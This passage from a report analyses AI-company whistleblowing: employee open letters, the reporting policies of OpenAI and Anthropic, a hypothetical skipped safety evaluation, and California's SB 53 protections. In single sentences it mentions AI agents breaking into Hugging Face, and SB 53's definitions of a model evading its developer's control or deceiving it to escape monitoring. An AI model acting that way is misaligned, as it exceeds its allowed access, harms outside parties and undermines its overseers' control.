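OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the principles. A spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". The company also cited its anonymous integrity hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, led by board members and company safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. Google declined to comment to the New York Times.

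The hotline met part of the second principle, but nothing in OpenAI's statement suggested that reports would reach a regulator or an independent organization. The signatories had asked for outside recipients because they did not trust the company to judge itself, and a committee of its own directors and staff would not reassure them. Saunders complained to TIME that Altman sat on both the committee and the board, and that nobody could say no to him.

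### Letters supporting California's SB 1047

Later that summer, employees turned to legislators. SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to publish safety protocols and protected employees who reported certain severe risks. An Assembly committee had recommended stronger whistleblower protections in June, shortly after the Right to Warn letter, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

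OpenAI opposed the bill. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), dated 22 August, the two former employees urged California's leaders to pass it. They argued that AI companies had already promised to do most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul.

They also praised the bill for protecting only disclosures to government officials, which they considered a careful balance with intellectual property. In the fourth principle of their earlier letter, the signatories had asked for a right to go public mainly because employees had no adequate alternative. SB 1047 would have provided one by letting employees report an unreasonable risk of critical harm to the state attorney general, whether or not it was illegal.

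On 9 September 2024, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting California's AI bill, Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported. They argued that companies could feasibly adopt reasonable safeguards and test whether their most powerful models might cause severe harm. The San Francisco Standard counted 37 signatories whose employers opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta, according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of the month.

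### The campaign to publish reporting policies

In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign with a less ambitious demand. AIWI's *AI Companies* called on the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies so that employees and outsiders could judge them. It had at least 35 signatories, mostly organizations and scholars who work on whistleblowing or AI, whereas the earlier letters came mainly from insiders.

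AIWI asked for two levels of openness. At the first level, a company publishes its policy, including who may report, what they may report, who investigates, how long investigations take, and whether employees can enforce the company's promises. At the second level, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, the number of retaliation complaints, and the share of people who reported concerns and later left the company. When the campaign started, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies AIWI examined that had published its policy, and none had published results.

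AIWI asked for much less than the Right to Warn letter did. A reporting policy describes a procedure, so publishing it should not reveal trade secrets. AIWI acknowledged that publishing a policy doesn't make it good, but publication lets job applicants compare employers and lets lawyers find gaps before an employee relies on the policy. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, still responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Without the company's name or legal reasons, it is hard to know whether it objected to the demand itself or to something AIWI had said about the company.

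In December 2025 the National Whistleblower Center (2025) and other organizations also wrote to lawmakers, urging them to reject any measure that would override state AI laws, partly because those laws can protect whistleblowers.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest employee letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026), but it did not ask for a pause. The signatories worried that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities would then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains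 that they wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list posted by a GitHub user, shows that 1,134 people signed on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A day later the total had passed 1,200, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the first signatories. So were Nanda and Ziegler, who had signed the Right to Warn letter, and Achiam, who had attacked it.

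No current OpenAI employee signed the 2024 Right to Warn letter by name, but many signed Pacing the Frontier by name. This does not show that criticizing the company had become safe, because the signatories of the later letter asked the government to act and did not accuse their employers of anything. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman also said publicly that the industry might have to pace AI development. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Some may have valued their privacy, but others may have felt that a public position on AI risk could still harm their careers.

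### Signing a letter and blowing the whistle

A whistleblower reports specific information, whereas people who sign an open letter usually offer an opinion, which carries weight because of their number and expertise. The Right to Warn letter was public and critical but disclosed no particular wrongdoing or danger. Its signatories asked for conditions under which they could safely blow the whistle. Saunders came much closer to whistleblowing three months later, when he told senators about specific security failures at OpenAI.

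Open letters can nevertheless show how many insiders share a view. Employees who disagree with their company in private may not know whether their colleagues do too. In 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military AI, after Anthropic had rejected an arrangement with the U.S. Department of War. They wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that a competitor would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

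Signatories who reveal nothing confidential do not breach an NDA, but whistleblower statutes seldom protect them. Their main protection is their number, since a company cannot easily dismiss hundreds of researchers whom its competitors would hire. The federal National Labor Relations Act also protects many private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union, but it excludes supervisors. The Act would probably be more likely to protect signatories of a letter about exit agreements and retaliation than signatories of one about the pace of AI research.

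A person with confidential evidence usually has no large group to join in reporting it. For example, an evaluator who finds that her company's model could help someone attack a hospital could sign Pacing the Frontier alongside her chief executive, but signing would not allow her to show anyone the test results. If she reported them, she might have to do so alone.

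## What the reporting policies of OpenAI and Anthropic say

An employee with confidential evidence will usually report it internally first, and her employer's reporting policy determines who reads the report and what they have to do about it. OpenAI published a three-page policy in October 2024 and replaced it on 12 January 2026 with a thirteen-page one, the latest version publicly known. Anthropic first published a policy in December 2025. In March 2026 it posted a revision that its staff had received in February.

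The policies differ most in scope. OpenAI's covers almost any wrongdoing or safety concern, from harassment to a dangerous model, while Anthropic's covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). But Anthropic promises to investigate every report of a breach, whereas OpenAI gives many safety concerns only a review.

### Who may report at OpenAI, and about what

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) asked officers, employees and "extended workers", such as contractors, to report suspected misconduct and any other violation of law or company policy. Its examples included AI safety concerns, but only where someone had violated a law or a company policy on safe development. OpenAI treated objections to product launches, research plans or strategy as concerns about "business or policy decisions" and referred them to the teams in charge of the subject. If an engineer thought a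 launch was reckless but within the rules, her complaint might therefore have gone to the people who had planned it.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has a separate category for these worries, called AI Safety Concerns. It covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include noncompliance with the company's Preparedness Framework, gaps in red-teaming, weak safeguards against known misuse, and new risks from a model's growing capabilities. Employees don't have to allege that anyone broke a law or a rule, so they can report the kind of danger that, as the Right to Warn signatories complained, was not yet illegal.

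The 2026 policy applies to employees, interns, agents, the extended workforce and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. It therefore covers contractors, whom section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code leaves out. OpenAI asks members of its extended workforce to go to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. Outside the European Union, the policy's definition of who is covered does not mention former employees, although someone who has left may know more about a past decision than anyone still at the company.

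OpenAI protects people who report in good faith, a term it left undefined in 2024. It now defines the term as requiring "a reasonable belief" that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. Good faith ordinarily means only an honest belief, so OpenAI's definition is closer to the reasonable-cause test in California law. A report that the employee knows to be false or misleading counts as bad faith. An employee whose belief is sincere but unreasonable fits neither description and cannot be sure of protection.

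The 2024 policy also promised protection "even if the concern later turns out to be unsubstantiated". OpenAI has dropped those words, though a reasonable belief can turn out to be wrong. The change probably matters little to an engineer who has test logs, but it could matter more to someone who reports a suspicion about a project she can see only part of.

### Investigations and reviews

OpenAI investigates Misconduct, which it defines as conduct that violates law, regulation or company policy, or that endangers workplace health and safety. Employees may report it to their manager, Human Resources, Legal, Compliance, the security investigators or OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns any credible allegation to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations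 or Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.

The investigator then discusses the findings with departments such as Human Resources and agrees on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager". OpenAI promises to update the person who raised the concern within 30 days of their report, unless there are extenuating circumstances. It may also tell the board's Audit Committee about a serious allegation. In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it may contact the person who made the report again 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

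OpenAI handles an AI Safety Concern differently. It thinks employees should usually raise the concern first in ordinary discussions during research, product development and launches, because the people who evaluate it need a lot of context. But employees may take it to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then consults subject experts to check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision "based on sufficient information".

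Compliance may conclude that the company is already handling the matter as a business or policy decision with the appropriate people involved, or it may escalate the concern. It can escalate to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that makes recommendations about model risk) or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The employee has no right to insist on escalation. OpenAI says the process "is not considered a formal investigation".

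An investigator finds out what happened and whether it broke a rule, while a reviewer checks who made a decision and what they knew. Suppose a safety team finds that a model can help plan a cyberattack. If the executives who approved the release never received the result, the reviewer should discover this and send them the result. If they read it and approved the release anyway, Compliance could close the review without judging whether they were right.

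OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this design. Many safety decisions are judgments about how much risk to accept. A compliance officer has no rule to check them against and often lacks the expertise to reconsider them, so it is sensible to make sure that people with the authority and expertise have the evidence. But an employee who thinks those people are the problem cannot get an independent judgment through the policy.

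She also has no deadline. The targets of two business days and 30 days appear only in the procedure for Misconduct. For an AI Safety Concern, Compliance promises to follow up and to tell the employee when the review ends. A company can release a model within days of a final test, so a review without a deadline could easily end after the release it was supposed to inform.

OpenAI's 2026 policy makes it harder to get an investigation into breaches of the company's own safety rules. In 2024, OpenAI listed any violation of company policy on AI safety as an example of misconduct. The equivalent example now covers only violations of law and "intentional violations" of company policy, and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework is listed among the AI Safety Concerns. A team that broke the framework through carelessness or a sincere misreading of a requirement would probably face a review rather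 than an investigation.

An employee could still argue for an investigation because the general definition of Misconduct includes any violation of company policy, but the more specific wording weakens that argument. That wording is also hard to apply, because nobody may know whether a breach was intentional until someone has investigated it. OpenAI does not explain who decides this when a report arrives.

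### Anonymity at OpenAI

In a post announcing the 2026 policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Integrity Line began in April 2024, a month later than Jason Kwon had told senators. Employees can use it at any hour, in writing or by voice, and the Compliance team can use it to ask anonymous reporters questions and receive their answers. OpenAI says it cannot get the metadata that would identify a reporter. Employees cannot verify this, but the site is outside OpenAI's domain, so they could presumably open it on a personal device at home.

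Even without metadata, a manager might identify an anonymous reporter by comparing the details of a report with the list of people who had seen a test result. In 2024 OpenAI prohibited its personnel from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who reported anonymously through the line. The published 2026 policy has no such prohibition, though the rule may still be in the employee handbook or another internal document. A manager who punished a suspected reporter would still break the rule against retaliation.

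When employees give their names, OpenAI promises to keep their reports confidential, sharing names and other details only with a limited number of people who need them. In the European Union, it also promises not to reveal their identity beyond authorized staff without their explicit consent, unless the law requires it. AIWI pointed out that employees elsewhere have no equivalent promise about consent.

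### What OpenAI employees may tell outsiders

Under the 2026 policy, OpenAI staff are "always free" to report concerns to outside authorities, including regulators, law enforcement and legislative bodies such as Congress. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against those who do so in good faith. The policy also links to the California attorney general's hotline, which it says employees can use to report potentially catastrophic safety issues or any failure by OpenAI to comply with SB 53.

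Employees do not have to notify OpenAI beforehand, which rules out the consent requirement that whistleblowers alleged in their complaint to the SEC. The 2024 version of the policy was weaker on this point. OpenAI stated that it did not prohibit lawful disclosures to agencies that enforce laws or regulations, but it did not mention advance notice or Congress.

The current permission also covers "concerns" in general, so an employee can use it even when nobody has broken a law. For example, an evaluator who believes a lawful release is dangerous could tell a congressional committee without violating the policy.

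OpenAI gives no similar freedom to talk to private outsiders. It classes unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as Misconduct. It also distinguishes between raising a concern and revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees from doing unless the law gives them a right to. OpenAI justifies this partly by the importance of its technology to national security.

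The word "unauthorized" can be hard to apply for safety researchers, who often work with outside evaluators. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to third-party safety organizations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports OpenAI's reply that the three had violated its policies on sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising concerns.

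### The appendix for the European Union

The rules on public disclosure are different in EU countries where OpenAI has at least 50 employees. An appendix to OpenAI's policy sets out extra rights under EU whistleblower law. These rights extend to former employees, job applicants, subcontractors, shareholders and people who help someone report. The appendix covers potential breaches of EU law, even when it is unclear how the law applies.

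EU law may also protect a person who tells the media or a civil society organization if she has already reported internally or to an authority and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit. It may also protect her if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public interest is imminent or manifest, or that a report to an authority would expose her to retaliation or lead someone to conceal or destroy evidence. OpenAI warns that the law may not protect public disclosure in other circumstances.

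The first of these grounds resembles the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter. It is easier to apply because a legal time limit helps determine when a process has failed, but it is narrower because the information must generally concern a breach of law.

OpenAI's supplement for Ireland is broader. It lists gross mismanagement and actions that endanger health, safety or the environment among the wrongdoings that Irish law recognizes. An engineer in Dublin might have protection for reporting a dangerous release that broke no law, while a colleague in San Francisco with the same evidence would have to rely on OpenAI's promise or on SB 53. The appendix only summarizes these laws, and a court would apply the laws themselves.

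### What Anthropic's policy covers

Anthropic's published policy covers noncompliance with the RSP. When AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) appeared, Anthropic handled other misconduct and violations of law under separate, broader policies that it had not made public, so outsiders could not compare its treatment of fraud or harassment with OpenAI's. Anthropic wrote the published policy for its employees and board members, but AIWI thought it also seemed to let research partners and evaluation organizations use the reporting channel.

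Anthropic employees have other ways to raise some safety concerns that fall outside the RSP. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use of the company's services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, in addition to the anonymous channel for RSP violations. An engineer worried about a danger the RSP does not address could post in the forum, but Anthropic's duty to investigate reports of RSP violations would not apply to her post.

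Anthropic's policy depends on the RSP, so what employees can report under the policy changes whenever Anthropic revises the RSP. The update log of Anthropic (2026) lists a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026 and three more versions by the end of May. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. If Anthropic removes a commitment from the RSP, an employee who thinks the removal is dangerous has no breach to report. An OpenAI employee could still report such a removal as an AI Safety Concern.

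### Who receives a report at Anthropic

By default, reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who oversees the RSP. In December 2025 this was co-founder Jared Kaplan. Under the version of the reporting policy published that month, a report about the RSO's own behavior went to Anthropic's president, according to AIWI.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* expanded the reporting channels. In the current text, the company commits to giving staff a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

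Employees need these alternatives because the RSO has conflicting roles. The same person approves decisions to develop or deploy models, interprets the RSP, and receives reports that someone has violated it. Combining these roles lets someone who knows the policy well correct mistakes quickly, but an alleged violation will often concern a decision that the RSO approved.

A board member may not be fully independent either. Daniela Amodei, the president, is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and both have served on the board. Anthropic could meet its commitment by directing reports to a board member whom some employees would hesitate to approach with concerns about senior management.

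Staff can also report anonymously through a hotline run by an outside company, NAVEX, which should make it harder for Anthropic to trace a report through its own computer systems.

### What Anthropic does with a report

The February version introduced a way for employees to ask informally about a possible RSP violation without triggering an investigation. This suits an engineer who doesn't know whether a requirement applies to a particular model and would hesitate to start a formal process over a quick question.

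The rule can also mislead people. An employee might describe a serious breach to an executive and believe she has reported it, while Anthropic has no duty to investigate unless she states clearly that she is making a report. An informal question may also weaken her anonymity, since anyone who remembers it could guess who wrote a later hotline report.

Anthropic commits to investigating reports promptly, taking proportionate corrective action if it substantiates them, and documenting its findings. The RSP sets no deadline. Anthropic does not limit the duty to investigate to intentional violations, so a careless breach of the RSP should lead to an investigation, whereas a careless breach of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would probably lead to a review.

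Anthropic also updates its board every quarter on reports of noncompliance, "whether substantiated or not". This makes it harder for an executive to keep a complaint from the board by deciding that it has no merit, although the directors still depend on management's description of it. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. It may also tell the public, but it has not promised to.

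Like OpenAI, Anthropic protects people who report in good faith. An engineer who honestly but mistakenly thought that the RSP required a test should therefore still be protected.

Anthropic has also committed to commissioning a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed the RSP's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could presumably check whether Anthropic investigated reports and updated the board, but the review does not cover "substantive outcomes", such as whether an investigator was right to reject a complaint. Anthropic also promised ongoing monitoring and internal and external reviews in its December 2025 policy, according to AIWI. AIWI found no information in OpenAI's policy about how the company monitors its reporting system.

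### What Anthropic employees may tell outsiders

Anthropic's policy permits employees to report potential violations of law to outside authorities. OpenAI's permission is broader and covers concerns in general. An Anthropic employee who believes that the company has broken the RSP would first have to consider whether the breach might also be illegal, as it sometimes could be under SB 53. The policy doesn't clearly permit her to tell a regulator about a dangerous decision that complied with both the RSP and the law.

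The RSP gives employees more freedom to criticize. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about it. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause must let the person raise safety concerns and reveal that the clause exists. Anthropic made a promise about old agreements in 2024, and the RSP extends it to new ones.

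These terms do not permit anyone to release confidential evidence, such as test logs.

### A skipped evaluation at OpenAI

Suppose an engineer discovers, the day after a release, that nobody ran a cybersecurity evaluation she believes the company's rules required. She and about ten colleagues have seen the logs.

At OpenAI, the result depends first on which document required the evaluation. OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and European rules. That document overlaps with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which also covers practices beyond the company's legal duties.

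In the governance framework, OpenAI states that covered models undergo "a suite of scalable evaluations" before deployment. If the missing test was part of that suite, leaving it out may have violated SB 53. The engineer could then report a possible violation of law, which counts as Misconduct even if it was unintentional. But OpenAI describes the suite in general terms, so it might reply that the other tests were enough. Her case would be weaker still if the missing test had concerned harmful manipulation, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address this risk better than evaluations beforehand.

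If the Preparedness Framework alone required the test, the engineer needs evidence of intent to be confident of an investigation. A message in which a manager tells the team to skip the test and record it as complete would be strong evidence. OpenAI should then acknowledge her report within two business days and update her within 30 days. An investigator would establish the facts, and the appropriate manager would help decide the outcome.

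Without such evidence, Compliance would probably treat her report as an AI Safety Concern. The review could still work well if the people who approved the release believed the test had been done, because they would have based their decision on false information and Compliance would have a clear reason to escalate. If they knew about the omission and accepted it, Compliance could find that the right people had made an informed decision. It could also send the matter to the Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI relies on that group's recommendations when it justifies accepting a model's risks, so the engineer's concern might return to people who had supported the release.

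The governance framework offers one other route. OpenAI lists employee escalation among the ways it detects safety incidents, and its response teams investigate their causes. If someone had already used the model in a serious attack, the engineer's report could help start an investigation. A missing test that has not yet led to harm might not qualify as an incident.

### The same evaluation at Anthropic

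At Anthropic, the engineer would have to connect the missing test to a commitment in the RSP. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must document the evaluations of each model it covers. The company must also publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed. If the published analysis describes a test that never took place, she has good grounds to report a breach. If the test was only part of a team's internal plan, the RSP may not have required it.

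She is more likely to notice a discrepancy because Anthropic gives its staff fuller versions of these reports than it publishes. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive one with few redactions. Because so many people see the report, she can also report anonymously somewhat more safely if she relies only on what the Risk Report contains. If she cites the logs, Anthropic can narrow the search to the people who had access to them.

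She could first ask informally whether the RSP required the test. If she wants an investigation, she has to file a report, which goes by default to the RSO, who may have approved the release. She would do better to choose the executive outside the RSO's reporting line, or to state that her report concerns the RSO's conduct so that a board member receives it.

Anthropic would then have to investigate. But the RSO also decides how to interpret the RSP, and could conclude that the policy did not require this test. The board would still hear about her report in the next quarterly update, which might come weeks after the release.

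### If the company rejects the concern or dismisses the engineer

AIWI found no appeal procedure in OpenAI's policy for employees who disagree with the result of a report. The engineer could use the Integrity Line again with new evidence, or go to an outside authority. OpenAI's policy lets her report the omission to the California attorney general or Congress even if it was legal, while Anthropic's lets her report it to an authority if it might have broken the law. Neither company permits her to give the logs to a journalist, though the EU rules could protect her if she worked in Europe and the omission breached EU law.

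Suppose OpenAI then dismisses her. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes dismissal, demotion and deliberate isolation, and it treats retaliation as Misconduct, so she could ask for an investigation. OpenAI says it may discipline people who retaliate, up to dismissing them, but it does not promise to reinstate victims or pay their lost wages. It also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition, so her manager could argue that OpenAI dismissed her for poor work.

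To disprove that, she would need evidence, and OpenAI classes taking documents outside its IT system as theft "unless protected by law". If she copied the logs before losing access, OpenAI could cite the copying as a separate reason for dismissing her. AIWI also noted that OpenAI has not ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege over internal discussions of reports and investigations, which could keep them secret. Those discussions might contain the best evidence of why it dismissed her.

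The RSP commits Anthropic to protecting people from retaliation if they report noncompliance, but it does not specify a remedy. AIWI noticed that the December 2025 policy described internal reports of RSP noncompliance as legally protected, but it could not tell which law Anthropic meant, and the engineer's case could depend on that law.

At either company, she would therefore have to rely mainly on statute to get her job back or recover lost pay. Her case would be stronger if her original report described a possible violation of law and she kept proof of when she sent it and who received it. An anonymous report would make it harder to show that the company dismissed her for reporting, because she would have to prove that she wrote the report and that the company knew or suspected she had.

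## Whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 and in other laws

An engineer fired by OpenAI or Anthropic for raising a safety concern would probably look first to SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 turned several of the companies' safety promises into legal duties, so any employee who reports a breach of them is now reporting a legal violation. It also protects a smaller group, called covered employees, when they report a catastrophic danger that involves no legal violation.

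### Which companies SB 53 covers

The Act covers companies based on how much computation they use to train models and how much revenue they have. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Act's text in a public archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

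SB 53 bars all frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who make protected reports, but only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and run an anonymous reporting channel. In January 2026 LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as large. Anthropic had already published a framework to comply with the Act, so it evidently expected the Act to apply to it. Companies seldom disclose how much computing power they used to train a model, so an employee of a smaller developer may be unable to tell whether the Act protects her. The Act also covers only people whose employment contracts fall under California law.

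### How a safety framework becomes enforceable

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it reviews those measures before a release, and how it uses outside evaluators. If the company fails to comply with its own framework, the state attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

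If a company's framework commits it to testing every new model for help with biological weapons, releasing one without the test now violates a California statute, whereas before 2026 it would only have broken a promise. An employee with reasonable cause to believe the company has done this can tell a government agency or her manager, and section 1102.5 protects her because she is disclosing a violation. This applies whatever her job is, and SB 53 expressly preserves the right for employees who fall outside its definition of "covered employee."

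Employees can report other breaches of the Act in the same way. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. LawAI points out that this ban on false statements lets employees, for the first time, correct what companies say about their safety frameworks, although only by telling the authorities.

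The main weakness is that each company writes its own framework. SB 53 requires a description of the company's approach but sets no minimum standard, so a company can promise "appropriate testing", which is much harder to break than a promise to run a named test. A company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it does, an employee who considers the change reckless has no violation to report.

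Anthropic supported the bill partly because it thought competition might otherwise push companies to cut back their safety programs. In a letter quoted in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic argued that companies would now be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks. That is true of precise commitments, but the risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them.

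### Reporting a breach of Anthropic's RSP

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements, separate from the RSP, which it kept as a voluntary policy. OpenAI likewise keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework.

An Anthropic employee who discovers an RSP breach therefore has to check whether the compliance framework contains the same commitment. If it does, the breach probably violates SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects her if she reports it. If only the RSP contains it, Anthropic has broken its own policy but not necessarily the law. The company's reporting policy would cover her report, but she might have no statutory claim if Anthropic dismissed her for it.

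She could argue that the RSP is legally binding too. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The RSP fits that description, and Anthropic publishes it. Anthropic could reply that the Act requires one framework and that it has published a different document to meet that requirement. Anthropic's reading seems more natural, though the wording also allows hers.

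She would have a better argument if Anthropic had publicly misdescribed its conduct. If it published a report stating that it had run a test required by the RSP when it had not, that statement could violate SB 53 even though skipping the test did not. Her evidence would then need to include the published claim as well as the test logs.

### Dangers that break no law

SB 53's most important addition to California law is section 1107.1 of the Labor Code. It protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe she is reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

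A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage. The model must cause the harm in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
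- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. But section 1107.1 covers any general-purpose model a frontier developer builds, including those below the 10²⁶ threshold.

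LawAI criticizes the casualty threshold as unprecedented. Under New York's general whistleblower law, a danger to one person can be enough. LawAI also worries that the words "single incident" might exclude a model that contributed to hundreds of deaths in separate accidents. The reference to public health or safety may exclude other catastrophic risks, such as a model that could steal $2 billion from banks without hurting anyone, because a court might not regard the theft as a danger to public safety.

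The employee has to prove only that a reasonable person with her information could believe that 51 people would die, but she may have little basis for any number. LawAI fears that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to the same wording, arguing that its terms are inherently subjective and that researchers may disagree about what counts as a risk. Both objections have some force, because a company and an employee could read the same test result and reasonably disagree about whether the Act applies.

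### Who counts as a covered employee

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and certain cases of theft or tampering involving model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

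A narrow reading of "covered employee" would include only members of a team working on catastrophic risks. LawAI considers a broad reading possible too, which would include most employees whose work relates to AI safety, perhaps even everyone in information security. Security staff have a good argument for being covered because SB 53 defines critical safety incidents twice. Under the definition for companies' reports to the state, unauthorized access to model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Under the Labor Code definition, it also counts if it results in property damage or loss. An engineer who protects the weights from theft may therefore be a covered employee even if her company would not have to report a theft that injured nobody.

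Companies must inform covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by writing to each employee every year. An employee who receives an individual notice could use it as evidence that her employer regarded her as covered. An employee without one might still be covered, but she would have to convince a court of that after the company had retaliated.

LawAI acknowledges that limiting the protection to people who work on risk should produce better-informed reports. But people in other roles can also come across good evidence. An engineer might overhear, for example, that managers have dismissed a test result. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill's March 2025 version protected every employee and set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The legislature later halved that number and narrowed the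 group of employees the bill protected.

### Recipients and contracts

A covered employee may report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, though employees can report violations of law to it under section 1102.5.

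An employee could be fully protected for reporting a danger that breaks no law, yet the report might reach no one with the power to act on it. The attorney general can sue over a violation but, according to LawAI, has no clear mandate to intervene without one, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. The attorney general may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency.

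Frontier developers may not make or enforce contracts or policies that prevent covered employees from making these reports. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. A frontier developer that used such a term to block a report about a catastrophic danger would now break California law and possibly the SEC's rule.

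Section 1107.1 also lacks section 1102.5's exception for trade secrets. SB 53 instead protects the company's secrets after the report arrives, by exempting covered employees' reports from California's public records law and requiring the attorney general to strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security before passing a report on. An employee who hands over test results to report a catastrophic danger may therefore be safer than one who does so to report an ordinary violation under section 1102.5.

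The Act does not protect public disclosure, so NDAs and non-disparagement clauses still bind an employee who talks to a journalist or an independent researcher, even if she believes a disaster is imminent. Two of its supporters, Kokotajlo and Saunders, had earlier praised SB 1047 for confining disclosures to the government. The case for that limit is weaker when the officials who receive a disclosure have no clear power to stop the danger.

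The Act does not mention former employees either. A company could not use a contract to forbid a covered employee from making a protected report, but it is uncertain whether she could sue if she resigned, reported a danger and then lost access to equity sales.

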